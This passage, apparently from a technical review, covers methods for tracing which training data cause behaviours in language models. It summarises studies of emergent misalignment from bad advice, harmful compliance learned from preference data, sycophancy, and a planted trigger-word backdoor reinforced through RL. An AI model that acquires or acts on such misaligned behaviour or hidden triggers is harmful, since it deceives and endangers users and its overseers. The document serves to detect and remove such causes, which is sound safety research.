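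Both scores require only the original model, so the developer can flag transcripts before any fine-tuning. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) summarises the evidence from Chen and colleagues as strong correlations between how training data projects onto a persona vector and how the trait changes after fine-tuning. These correlations help a developer recognise a risky dataset, but testing whether the flagged examples are responsible requires removing them and training again.

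### Combining a direction with gradients

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, ran that test, and also developed a method that combines directions with influence scores. Concept Influence estimates how a document affects the position of an answer along v, instead of the probability of particular words. In the earlier notation, it keeps the score −bᵀH⁻¹g_z but replaces the query with

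$$b=\nabla_\theta\big[v\cdot a(x_{\text{test}};\theta)\big],$$

where x_test is an answer from the fine-tuned model. The researchers averaged this over the answers that showed the trait most strongly.

In one of the paper's examples, a misaligned model gave violent advice about revenge, with asides about identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. Ordinary influence functions linked the answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence linked it to examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. In the transcript case, ordinary influence functions might likewise link a pessimistic answer about insomnia to transcripts about insomnia.

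Kowal and colleagues also show that the projection difference is a rough approximation of Concept Influence. If we ignore the curvature, the score becomes

$$-v^{\top}M\,\nabla_a L(z),\qquad M=J_{\text{test}}J_{z}^{\top},$$

where each J describes how the activations on one text respond to small changes in the weights, and ∇ₐL(z) is the gradient of the document's loss with respect to its activations. M therefore describes how far learning from the document carries over to the test answer. The approximation replaces M with the identity matrix, as if everything carried over unchanged, and then replaces the remaining gradient with the difference between the two replies' activations. The first replacement is the more doubtful, because whether a transcript about grief affects answers about exams is exactly what the developer wants to know.

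The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with four training sets that cause emergent misalignment. Half of each set was good examples, and the other half was extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or wrong answers to school maths problems. The researchers ranked the examples, removed the highest or lowest ranked, trained again, and had a judge model score how "evil" or sycophantic the new model was.

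| Method | Time to score 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Plain projection | 57 seconds |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 seconds |

The last two times do not include estimating the curvature. In every setting, removing the top-ranked examples substantially reduced the trait, and Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions. Training only on the highest-scoring 10 to 20 per cent of examples could make a model more evil than training on the whole set.

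The low-compute projections also beat influence functions when the training subject was close to the test questions, as with medical advice and opinions. With the maths mistakes, the plain projection sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. We would expect this if little of the learning carried over in the way the approximation assumes. So projections may be adequate for tracing pessimism to pessimistic transcripts, but less reliable when the cause looks nothing like the behaviour.

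The comparison may be somewhat unfair to influence functions. Kowal and colleagues gave them the few answers that showed the trait most strongly and did not subtract the average score. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* did subtract it, and doing the same here might narrow the gap.

On human-written data, the plain projection did best, though it takes the least compute. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a set of conversations of which 2 to 3 per cent are toxic. Training on all of it raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on the 5 per cent that the plain projection ranked safest gave the same instruction score, with an evil score of 0.8. Some of this improvement may come from training on less data, since the evil score rose with the amount of data used. The whole effect is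 also less than two points on a 100-point scale.

### Behaviours that nobody named in advance

A persona vector can only detect a trait that someone thought to look for. If a developer tests only for pessimism, a new habit of blaming clients' parents could go unnoticed. Xiao and Aranguri partly avoid this problem by comparing a model's answers before and after a stage of training. They give both versions the same prompt, run both answers through the earlier version, and subtract one set of activations from the other. The result is a direction that represents whatever changed between the two answers.

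They applied the method to OLMo 2 7B and its 378,341 preference pairs, which train the model to favour an accepted answer to a prompt over a rejected one. Subtracting the rejected answer's activations from the accepted one's gives each pair a direction too, and the cosine between this direction and that of the change in behaviour measures how well the pair matches the change. Grouping prompts and pairs with similar patterns of cosines showed that the model had started to use bold headings and to answer short greetings at length. It had also started to comply with some harmful requests if they included a harmless instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. A person still has to read each group and decide what it represents.

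Xiao and Aranguri averaged the directions from 150 prompts that triggered the harmful change, removed the pairs that ranked highest by cosine similarity, and retrained the model from the earlier checkpoint. With no pairs removed, the model gave harmful answers to 7.6 per cent of the test prompts. The table shows the percentage after removing different numbers of pairs.

| Ranking method | Cost of ranking | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
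|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.7 |
| LESS (gradient similarity) | $320 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.8 |
| Judge model's toxicity ratings | $500 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Averaged direction | $30 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 |

Xiao and Aranguri conclude that their method outperforms the others, but the table supports this only for 30,000 pairs. LESS did better with 3,000 and about equally well with 12,000, and its reduction with 12,000 was nearly the same as the direction's with 30,000. The published error margins cover variation between test prompts but not between training runs. Results from the random removals ranged from 6.7 to 8.2, which suggests that runs can differ by a point or more. LESS leaves out most of the curvature, so the experiment does not compare directions with full influence functions.

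Needing less computation is a clearer advantage, but it applies only to the ranking. To find the 150 prompts, the researchers used another model to write 8,000 candidates, then sampled 100 answers to each, with and without the harmless instruction, from both versions of OLMo. That could amount to 3.2 million answers, and finding rare behaviours takes a lot of sampling whichever method is then used to trace them.

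Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in the 30,000 top-ranked pairs reduced the harmful rate to 1.7 per cent. Doing the same in 30,000 random pairs reduced it to 5.0 per cent, so the choice of pairs explains only part of the improvement. The researchers then checked which of 20 language models had written the accepted answers. Removing all the data from the four most over-represented models lowered the rate to 2.3 per cent. It fell to 1.2 per cent when they ranked pairs by the closest match among the 150 separate directions instead of by the average.

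The developer of the therapy model could use the same approach by comparing the control model's answers to the 500 client descriptions with those of the model trained on transcripts. The average difference would include pessimism, bodily metaphors and every other change, so the developer would still have to separate them. Grouping the transcripts by therapist or school of therapy might work better than ranking them individually.

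### Documents that express a trait without teaching it

A document can lie far along a direction and still have little effect on the model's behaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found good evidence of this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, where they looked for the origins of the features that Wang and colleagues had proposed as carriers of a misaligned persona.

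Researchers fine-tuned four open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. Afterwards, 17 to 35 per cent of the models' answers to general questions were misaligned. Using sparse autoencoders, the researchers compared these models with versions trained on good advice and identified features that had become more active. Steering Gemma 3 27B along one feature, without any harmful fine-tuning, made 62 per cent of its answers misaligned.

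The researchers then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated 23 of these features. The models' own pretraining data isn't public, so the documents came from the open Dolma 3 collection. The top results included pages about fictional villains and accounts of domination and abuse. The documents matched by the sarcasm features shared only a mocking tone, not a subject, so a text search could hardly have found them as a group.

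To test the documents, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the 1,000 documents that ranked highest for a feature. The feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases. But when they turned documents into pairs of prompts and answers, keeping the human authors' content and tone, the models did not become clearly misaligned. The highest rate of misalignment was 4.6 per cent, and 32 per cent of that model's answers were incoherent.

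They then had GPT-4o-mini write new prompts and answers, using the documents only as a starting point. Gemma 3 trained on these gave misaligned answers 10.4 per cent of the time, and under 10 per cent of its answers were incoherent. When the starting documents were random, the misalignment rate was 4.0 per cent. So the content of the top-ranked documents mattered, but only when the model could learn how to answer from the form it was in.

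Vetter and colleagues leave open whether the format or the machine-written phrasing made the difference. Hidden signals like those Cloud and colleagues found seem an unlikely explanation, because GPT-4o-mini and the Gemma models come from different families. The human-written text may also have failed more because the researchers were fine-tuning a finished assistant on web pages than because of what those pages teach during pretraining. The researchers lacked the resources to remove the documents and pretrain again, and did not compare their ranking with influence functions. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) follows four such directions through pretraining checkpoints, which can show when a direction is present but not which documents produced it.

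In the transcript case, a memoir of depression could rank above every therapy session for pessimism but teach the model nothing about how to talk to clients. The developer should therefore not rank different kinds of text in one list without testing each kind. *STRIDE* (2026) instead estimates how subsets of the training data shift a model's activations and infers the influence of single examples from those shifts. It reports higher accuracy than gradient methods on pretraining data, with about a tenth of the computation.

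### Pessimism, sadness and talk about sadness

Averaging removes random differences between answers, but not those that regularly accompany the trait. Pessimistic answers tend to mention sadness, so a direction for pessimism may partly measure sadness, or just the use of sad words.

Research on emotions shows how broad such directions can be. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling 171 different emotions, and derived a direction for each emotion from the model's activations. Each direction was active when someone expressed its emotion, when a text mentioned another person feeling it, and when a situation was likely to provoke it. A direction for sadness might therefore give similar scores to a despairing therapist, a despairing client and a cheerful lecture on despair.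 The model also has distinct representations for the present speaker's emotions and the other speaker's, which can help separate some of these cases. But according to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), the representations for the present speaker overlap with directions taken from third-person stories.

Vocabulary alone can produce some of the same results. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) sorted stories by emotion using averages of fixed word vectors, which are the same in every context. This method chose the correct emotion out of twelve for 41 to 51 per cent of stories, compared with 8 per cent for random guessing. A direction that sorts transcripts correctly may therefore be detecting little more than which words they contain. Sofroniew and colleagues have stronger evidence that their directions track meaning. They changed only the dose, from safe to dangerous,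 in a message about taking a painkiller, and activity along the directions changed too. Steering the model along these directions also changed its stated preferences, which word vectors cannot explain.

The developer can design the contrasting answers with this in mind. Both answers could acknowledge the same client's sadness in nearly the same words, with one expecting recovery and the other doubting it. Another option is to find a separate direction s for sadness, scaled to length 1, and subtract the overlap:

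$$v'=v-(v\cdot s)\,s.$$

Sofroniew and colleagues did something similar when they subtracted the main patterns of activity on emotionally neutral text from their directions. Because sadness and pessimism often occur together, subtracting one also removes some of the evidence for the other.

Supporters of these methods can reply that a ranking may be useful even if nobody is sure what the direction represents. Xiao and Aranguri base their causal claim on retraining, not on the cosines. If removing the top-ranked transcripts makes the model less pessimistic, and removing the same number of random ones does not, the top-ranked transcripts contribute to the pessimism. This is a good answer as long as clinicians or an independent judge score the retrained model's replies. If the developer measured the improvement along v itself, removing every transcript that mentions sadness could look like a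 success even if the model was as pessimistic about its clients as before.

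## Testing attributions when behaviour is diffuse

An attribution method scores every document, whether or not the document affected the model. Even a random ranking of the 2,000 therapy transcripts would have a top 20. The retraining test shows whether a ranking is better than random. The developer removes the highest-ranked documents, trains again, and checks whether the behaviour becomes weaker. The test is difficult for a habit such as naming defences, because each transcript may contribute very little and many may teach the same thing.

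### Predicting the results of retraining

A developer can retrain the model without the highest-ranked documents to test whether the remaining ones can still produce the behaviour. Because a smaller training set can change a model whichever documents are removed, the developer needs to compare the result with models trained after removing the same number of random documents. The developer can also train a model on only the highest-ranked documents to test whether they can produce the behaviour alone.

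These tests use only the ends of a ranking. To test all the scores together, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed the linear datamodeling score. It takes four steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, for example half of the documents each time.
2. Train one or more models on each subset, using different seeds, and average their behaviour scores.
3. Add up the attribution scores of the documents in each subset. This sum is the prediction for that subset.
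4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the measured behaviour.

In an invented example, a developer divides the transcripts into four batches with attribution scores of 5 (A), 3 (B), 1 (C) and 0 (D), and trains models on every pair of batches.

| Batches used | Prediction | Answers that name a defence |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 | 30% |
| A and C | 6 | 27% |
| A and D | 5 | 28% |
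| B and C | 4 | 24% |
| B and D | 3 | 22% |
| C and D | 1 | 20% |

Only two neighbouring pairs are in the wrong order, so the score is 0.94, where 1 is perfect. The score would be the same if the rates ran from 20.0 to 20.5 per cent in the same order. A high score therefore doesn't show that the documents made much difference, and the developer should also report the size of the effect.

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) used 100 subsets of the training data, which would take 500 training runs with five seeds for each. *Datamodels* (2022) instead fitted its scores directly to the results of retraining. The sums of these scores predicted the outputs of classifiers trained on new subsets almost perfectly, so adding scores can work well. But Park and colleagues warn that fitting accurate scores may require training tens or even hundreds of thousands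 of models.

### How noise hides small contributions

Measuring the contribution of a single transcript can take hundreds of thousands of training runs, as an earlier example showed. Removing several transcripts together makes the effect easier to detect. If changing the seed again moves the rate of naming defences by 3 points (one standard deviation), the standard error of the difference with n training runs on each side is

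$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{2\times 3^2}{n}}.$$

The table shows how large n must be for the standard error to be half the combined contribution, assuming each transcript contributes 0.01 points and the contributions are additive.

| Transcripts removed | Combined contribution | Runs on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 points | 720,000 |
| 10 | 0.1 points | 7,200 |
| 100 | 1 point | 72 |
| 400 | 4 points | 5 |

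The number of runs needed falls with the square of the group size, so in practice a developer can only check groups. Even with this many runs, an experiment would detect a real effect only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80 per cent takes roughly twice as many runs.

Noise also lowers the linear datamodeling score. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give a formula for this. Let λ be the variance between seeds divided by the variance that comes from real differences between subsets, and let R be the number of seeds per subset. For ordinary correlation,

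$$\text{measured correlation}=\frac{\text{true correlation}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

Their median estimate of λ was 0.19 for a fine-tuned text classifier, 0.39 for the small language model GPT-2, and 3.43 for an image classifier trained from scratch. With five seeds per subset, a perfect method would therefore score about 0.98 on the text classifier, 0.96 on GPT-2, and 0.77 on the image classifier.

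The test could work much less well for the transcripts. Suppose their contributions average 0.01 points, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The total contribution then varies between random halves of the transcripts by only about 0.22 points, which makes λ about 180. Even a perfect ranking would score about 0.16 with five seeds per half. If every transcript contributed exactly 0.01 points, all the halves would have the same total, and a ranking would have no differences to predict.

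Vary and colleagues correct for noise by estimating its variance from repeated runs on each subset and subtracting it. For example, suppose the averages of two runs have a variance of 3 across subsets, and single runs on the same subset have a variance of 4. Averaging two runs halves the noise variance to 2, which leaves 1 of the 3. A measured correlation of 0.40 then becomes 0.40 × √3, or about 0.69. In their experiments, this method reproduced the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer training runs.

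The correction would not help much with the transcripts. With 100 halves and two seeds each, the averages would have a variance of about 4.55, of which only 0.05 comes from the transcripts. The estimate of the total variance would typically be off by about 0.65 by chance, so the developer could not tell whether any real differences were left after the subtraction.

Low scores also have causes other than noise. In the GPT-2 experiment, EK-FAC, the influence method that approximates the curvature layer by layer, scored 0.46 even when averaged over ten models. Removing the noise would raise this to only about 0.48.

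### When either of two sets is enough

A retraining test can also miss a contribution when documents are redundant. Suppose the transcripts come from two clinics, A and B. The table compares three ways the two sets could together raise the rate of naming defences from 9 to 31 per cent.

| | Either set is enough | Effects add up | Both sets are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate with neither set | 9% | 9% | 9% |
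| Rate with only A | 31% | 20% | 9% |
| Rate with only B | 31% | 20% | 9% |
| Rate with both | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Fall when the developer removes only A | 0 points | 11 points | 22 points |
| Shapley value of A | 11 points | 11 points | 11 points |

If either set alone is enough to produce the behaviour, removing only A or only B changes nothing. Both sets therefore get a score of zero, although removing them together lowers the rate by 22 points.

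The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids this by averaging a set's contribution over every order in which the developer could add the sets. If v is the rate for a given combination, the value of A is

$$\phi_A=\tfrac12\big[v(A)-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(A,B)-v(B)\big].$$

When either set alone is enough to produce the whole effect, A adds 22 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its value is the average, 11 points. B's value is also 11, and the two values add up to the whole effect.

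But the Shapley value of A is 11 in all three columns. It divides the credit between the sets but doesn't show whether they duplicate, add to or depend on each other. The developer should therefore also report the rates for all four combinations. Four runs of each combination, 16 in all, would give the Shapley value a standard error of 1.5 points. The number of combinations doubles with every additional set, so eight sets would have 256 combinations, and treating 2,000 transcripts individually would give far too many to test. Researchers can estimate Shapley values from a sample of combinations, but this still takes a lot of retraining.

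Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) study what happens when researchers use fixed scores for documents that interact, in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*. Let z_A be 1 if the developer uses set A and 0 otherwise, and define z_B the same way for set B. If either set alone produces the full effect, the rate is 9 + 22(z_A + z_B − z_A z_B). Because of the product term, adding A has no effect once B is present. A sum of fixed scores has no product term, so no choice of scores can describe this case correctly.

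The researchers fitted a compact model that allows interactions among many sets. They tested it on small networks trained to combine three relations, where some training groups were deliberately interchangeable and others worked only together. One version had 89 per cent less prediction error than a model with fixed scores. The improvement was smaller in a more ordinary experiment on learning facts, where the share of variance explained on new subsets rose from 58 to 67 per cent. Fixed scores may therefore be a reasonable approximation when documents overlap only a little, but therapy transcripts from the same school probably overlap a lot.

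Redundancy also affects the choice of subset size. If any 200 transcripts are enough to produce the whole habit, every random half contains far more than it needs. The models trained on those halves would all name defences equally often, and the linear datamodeling score would measure only noise. The developer would need subsets of fewer than 200 transcripts to see any differences.

### Which examples of bad advice matter most

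*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* provides the best evidence on a diffuse behaviour. It studies emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow training on narrow bad advice. Paulo and colleagues ranked examples of bad advice by influence, using the score-weighted query described earlier, then tested the rankings by retraining, mostly with the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. Each training set contained 5,900 examples about cars, careers or education. They trained 12 models per condition, combining four random starting states with three orderings of the data.

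The main results are for career advice. For comparison, the researchers ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that estimates how harmful a text is without using the trained model.

| Examples removed from the training set | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20% according to WildGuard | about 45% |
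| Least harmful 20% according to WildGuard | about 47% |

If training runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two averages of 12 runs has a standard error of 1.2 points. On that assumption, the 5-point fall and the 10-point rise are both much too large to be noise. The ranking therefore contains information about contribution, and more than WildGuard's ratings do. EK-FAC did slightly better than plain gradient similarity.

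Removing the least influential examples of bad advice made the model worse, possibly because those examples are mild and removing them leaves a higher share of strikingly bad advice in the training set. One of the least influential examples recommends a beginners' course to a software engineer with 14 years of experience. One of the most influential tells a user to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. Paulo and colleagues also repeated some examples to keep the number of training steps constant. The results hardly changed, so the number of steps does not explain the effect.

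Two other checks make the result more convincing. The researchers had calculated influence from the same 44 questions they used to measure misalignment, so the ranking might have worked only for those questions. But rankings based on half the questions worked about as well on the full set. Ranking the examples by length or training loss predicted almost nothing.

To test whether the middle of the ranking was also informative, the researchers divided the ranked examples into ten equal groups and trained separate models on each. Compared with training on a random tenth, training on the most influential tenth raised the misalignment rate by about 20 points, and training on the least influential tenth lowered it by about 20. The groups in between mostly followed the predicted order. WildGuard's ranking showed a similar but generally weaker trend.

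Low-ranked examples still cause harm, however, so removing the top-ranked ones does not make the remaining data safe. Training on 5 per cent of the data, or 295 examples, produced misalignment rates from about 20 to as much as 60 per cent, depending on which examples the researchers chose. Before fine-tuning, more than 95 per cent of the model's answers were aligned.

These results also show that the examples were highly redundant. A random 5 per cent of them misaligned the model slightly more than the whole set did, so the other 95 per cent were unnecessary. This helps to explain why removing the top 20 per cent had such a modest effect, since the remaining examples could still teach nearly the same behaviour.

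The removal test would be even less sensitive for the transcripts. Removing the most influential fifth of the career advice eliminated about an eighth of the increase in misalignment. If the transcripts raise the rate of naming defences by 8 points, as in the worked estimate, an eighth of that is 1 point, and measuring it would take at least 72 runs on each side. Comparing models trained only on the highest and lowest tenths may be more efficient, since those models differed by about 40 points in the bad-advice experiment. But 200 transcripts might be too few to change the model at all, because training once on 1 per cent of the examples in that experiment caused little misalignment.

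Influence rankings transfer only partly between models, which matters to a developer who wants to save computation by ranking data with a small model and using the result for a larger one. Paulo and colleagues compared rankings from eleven models in the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families. Rankings from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. For most pairs of different models, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.6 on car advice, and some pairs had negative correlations on career and educational advice. When the researchers filtered OLMo's training data with another model's ranking, the effect was usually in the right direction but smaller than with OLMo's own ranking. Models from the same family were not clearly better substitutes.

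The researchers couldn't fully explain why some examples had more influence than others. The influential ones tended to be more obviously wrong and more confident, but ranking by these qualities worked less well than ranking by influence. A clinician who reads the top-ranked transcripts might likewise find a plausible common feature that explains only part of their effect.

### Do influence functions find the right documents?

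In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reached a much more negative conclusion. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models of about seven billion parameters on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples, then tested whether three gradient-based methods and RepSim linked harmful answers to the harmful examples. RepSim ranks examples by how similar the model's internal activations for them are to those for the answer.

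The table shows the results for 20 harmful examples among 230 harmless ones. "First" is how often a harmful example ranked first, and "top 20" is the share of the harmful examples that ranked in the top 20.

| Method | Llama 2, first | Llama 2, top 20 | Mistral, first | Mistral, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.1% | 13.4% | 21.2% | 10.7% |
| LiSSA (influence function) | 0.3% | 14.3% | 21.2% | 10.8% |
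| DataInf (influence function) | 7.3% | 13.6% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| RepSim | 97.7% | 51.3% | 96.0% | 16.1% |

A random ranking would put a harmful example first 8 per cent of the time. Two methods did far worse on Llama 2, which suggests a systematic error rather than a weak signal. Perhaps a few harmless examples had such large gradients that they ranked first for almost every answer. RepSim nearly always put a harmful example first, but on Mistral it missed most of the other harmful examples.

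Li, Zhao and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that even a little damping can make the curvature correction almost irrelevant, because the loss has almost no curvature in most directions. This fits the similar results obtained with and without the correction. The second is that fine-tuning may not have reached the stable minimum that the theory requires. The third is that changes in a model's weights do not reflect changes in its behaviour. Training on harmless examples moved the weights about as far as training on harmful ones, but only the harmful examples made the model comply with dangerous requests. This argument is weaker, because influence scores depend on the direction in which the weights move as well as the distance, and changes of equal length can have completely different effects.

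A more basic difficulty is that the main tests rely on the assumption that the harmful examples were the most influential. This is plausible for harmful answers, but the tests then measure how well a method recognises harmful examples, which can differ from how well it finds the examples that contributed most to the behaviour. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, WildGuard separated them almost perfectly, scoring 0.9998 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. EK-FAC scored 0.917, yet removing the examples it ranked highest reduced misalignment slightly more than removing those WildGuard ranked highest.

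Li, Zhao and colleagues ran one retraining check, fine-tuning models only on the examples each method selected. RepSim's selections gave better results on tasks about emotions and grammar, and all the methods did about equally well on maths. This is evidence for RepSim, but the check measured how well a model learns a task, not the origin of a diffuse habit. In Park and colleagues' tests on image and text classifiers, methods based on representation similarity could not usefully predict the results of retraining, and influence functions also did poorly.

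The positive and negative results are compatible. Paulo and colleagues combined hundreds of scored answers into one query and used similarity measures that ignore gradient size, while Li, Zhao and colleagues traced answers individually. Influence methods can find useful groups of documents in one setting and fail in another, so a developer can't rely on a method's general reputation.

### Can a cheap method replace an expensive one?

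Retraining takes a lot of compute, so people may trust a ranking too readily when several methods agree on it. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods of four types, based on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings, or shared words. They fine-tuned each of seven models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on five datasets and scored 1,000 random documents for every combination.

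They measured agreement mainly by the rank correlation between the methods' complete rankings and by how often one method's scores correctly predicted which of two documents another method would rank higher, where chance is 50 per cent. This accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only for methods of the same type. Across types, it exceeded 65 per cent only between shared-word methods and embeddings. Gradient-based and embedding-based rankings were almost uncorrelated. These patterns changed little between models.

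Schoenegger and Roth conclude that a method that needs little computation can replace one that needs much more only if both are of the same type. For example, a developer might use gradient similarity to choose 400 transcripts and then apply a full influence function to those. Replacing the influence function with a keyword search would be much riskier.

Even within a type, the prediction test may overstate how well methods agree. Some gradient methods predicted each other's choices between pairs well, although their complete rankings had almost no correlation on average. This can happen because the researchers fitted a separate predictor for each test answer, and the predictor could reverse a method's order. Suppose two methods agree on 80 per cent of pairs for half of the answers and on 20 per cent for the other half. Their average correlation is about zero, but the predictor is right 80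 per cent of the time because it reverses the order for the second half. To replace a compute-heavy method with a lighter one in this way, the developer would first need enough scores from the heavy method to know when to reverse the lighter one's order.

The researchers also read examples to see why the methods disagreed. Keyword search often matched repeated instructions and templates, while gradients and embeddings tended to group examples by the kind of task or answer. If all the transcripts from one clinic begin with the same introduction, a keyword search could pick them because of that introduction alone.

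Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain models without the selected documents, so their results do not show which methods are right. Two gradient methods could agree because they share an error. Agreement between methods of different types would be more reassuring, but it is rarer, and when such methods disagree, the disagreement does not show which one to reject.

### When the model writes its own training data

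In online reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, so the developer has no fixed set of documents to rank. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested whether attribution methods can identify the answers that taught a model a new behaviour. Nautiyal first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on ten examples in which the made-up word "frobnitz" led to the reply "QZXBT", then strengthened the habit with reinforcement learning. During the first 200 of 1,000 steps, half of the answers could receive a large bonus for containing "QZXBT".

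In an earlier, closely matched experiment, where the bonuses continued throughout training, Nautiyal removed the rewarded answers and retrained the model. It then gave the planted reply 35, 15 and 30 percentage points less often across three seeds. Removing the same number of other answers had no effect, so the rewarded answers as a group contributed to the behaviour.

About 38 to 42 per cent of the attribution methods' top-ranked answers had received a bonus, compared with 9 per cent expected by chance. But ranking training steps by gradient size, without any information about the behaviour, did equally well and beat every targeted method on two of the three seeds.

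This happened because training compares the four answers the model writes to each prompt and favours those with above-average rewards. If all four get the same reward, they have no effect on the weights. The bonuses created differences in reward and therefore larger gradients, so the methods had mostly found the steps in which the model was learning something, not the answers that taught it the habit.

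Nautiyal then calculated gradients for individual answers, using new answers from a saved copy of the model because the logs did not contain the original text. Fluency also confounded the results, because the model had learned the habit so well that answers without "QZXBT" were unusual for it. Ranking answers by their probability alone did at least as well as the gradient methods. The table shows the results corrected for fluency. Each figure is the probability that an answer with the planted reply ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is chance.

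| Seed | Direction of the gradient | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

Which measure did better changed from seed to seed. A new sample of answers from the same copy of the model lowered the 0.62 for seed 1 to 0.53, which could easily be chance. A developer with only one run and one sample could have reached either conclusion.

The experiment covers one small model and one planted word, so it doesn't show that attribution always fails in reinforcement learning. But the planted reply was a single, easily recognised string with a known cause, and a warm or pessimistic manner should be harder to trace. Nautiyal found one consistent signal, in the gradients of the "QZXBT" tokens. This might help to trace a clinical label such as "intellectualisation", but a tone that affects nearly every sentence has no such tokens. Nautiyal also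 cites Blank and colleagues (2026), who found sycophancy spread so widely across a preference dataset that they could not filter it out without removing much of the data.

Testing parts of the reward may be more practical than testing individual answers. In Schmidgall and colleagues' psychiatric intake experiment, a judge scored 28 aspects of each interview. To find out why the agent became better at building trust, researchers could remove the items about trust from the reward and retrain with several random seeds. This would test part of the reward as the source of the change, and would need far fewer comparisons than testing thousands of interviews.

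### What to state about an attribution

An attribution for a clinical behaviour should come with enough detail for someone else to judge it. The figures in this example are invented.

| Item | What the developer might write |
|---|---|
| Query | The percentage of answers that name a defence, with influence calculated from 250 client descriptions and tested on 250 others. Clinicians checked a sample of the judge model's scores. |
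| Control | Models trained without 400 random transcripts, with the same number of training steps. |
| Seeds | Twelve runs per condition, with a standard deviation of 3 points between runs. |
| Group size | The 400 highest-ranked of 2,000 transcripts. |
| Retraining result | 26 per cent without the selected transcripts and 29 per cent without the random ones. The 95 per cent interval for the difference is 0.5 to 5.5 points. |

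The developer should also name the attribution method, say whether they chose it before seeing any results, and compare it with simple rankings by length and gradient size. This result would support the claim that the 400 transcripts together contribute to the habit, but it would not support a claim about any one of them or show that the other 1,600 have no effect.

If both rates had been 29 per cent, the interval would run from about −2.5 to 2.5 points. The 400 selected transcripts might then have no effect, or one too small for the test to detect, or the other 1,600 might produce the same habit. Training models on the 400 alone would help to distinguish these possibilities. If the rate is 21 per cent without any transcripts and 29 per cent with the 400 alone, the 400 can produce the habit but aren't needed when the other 1,600 are present.
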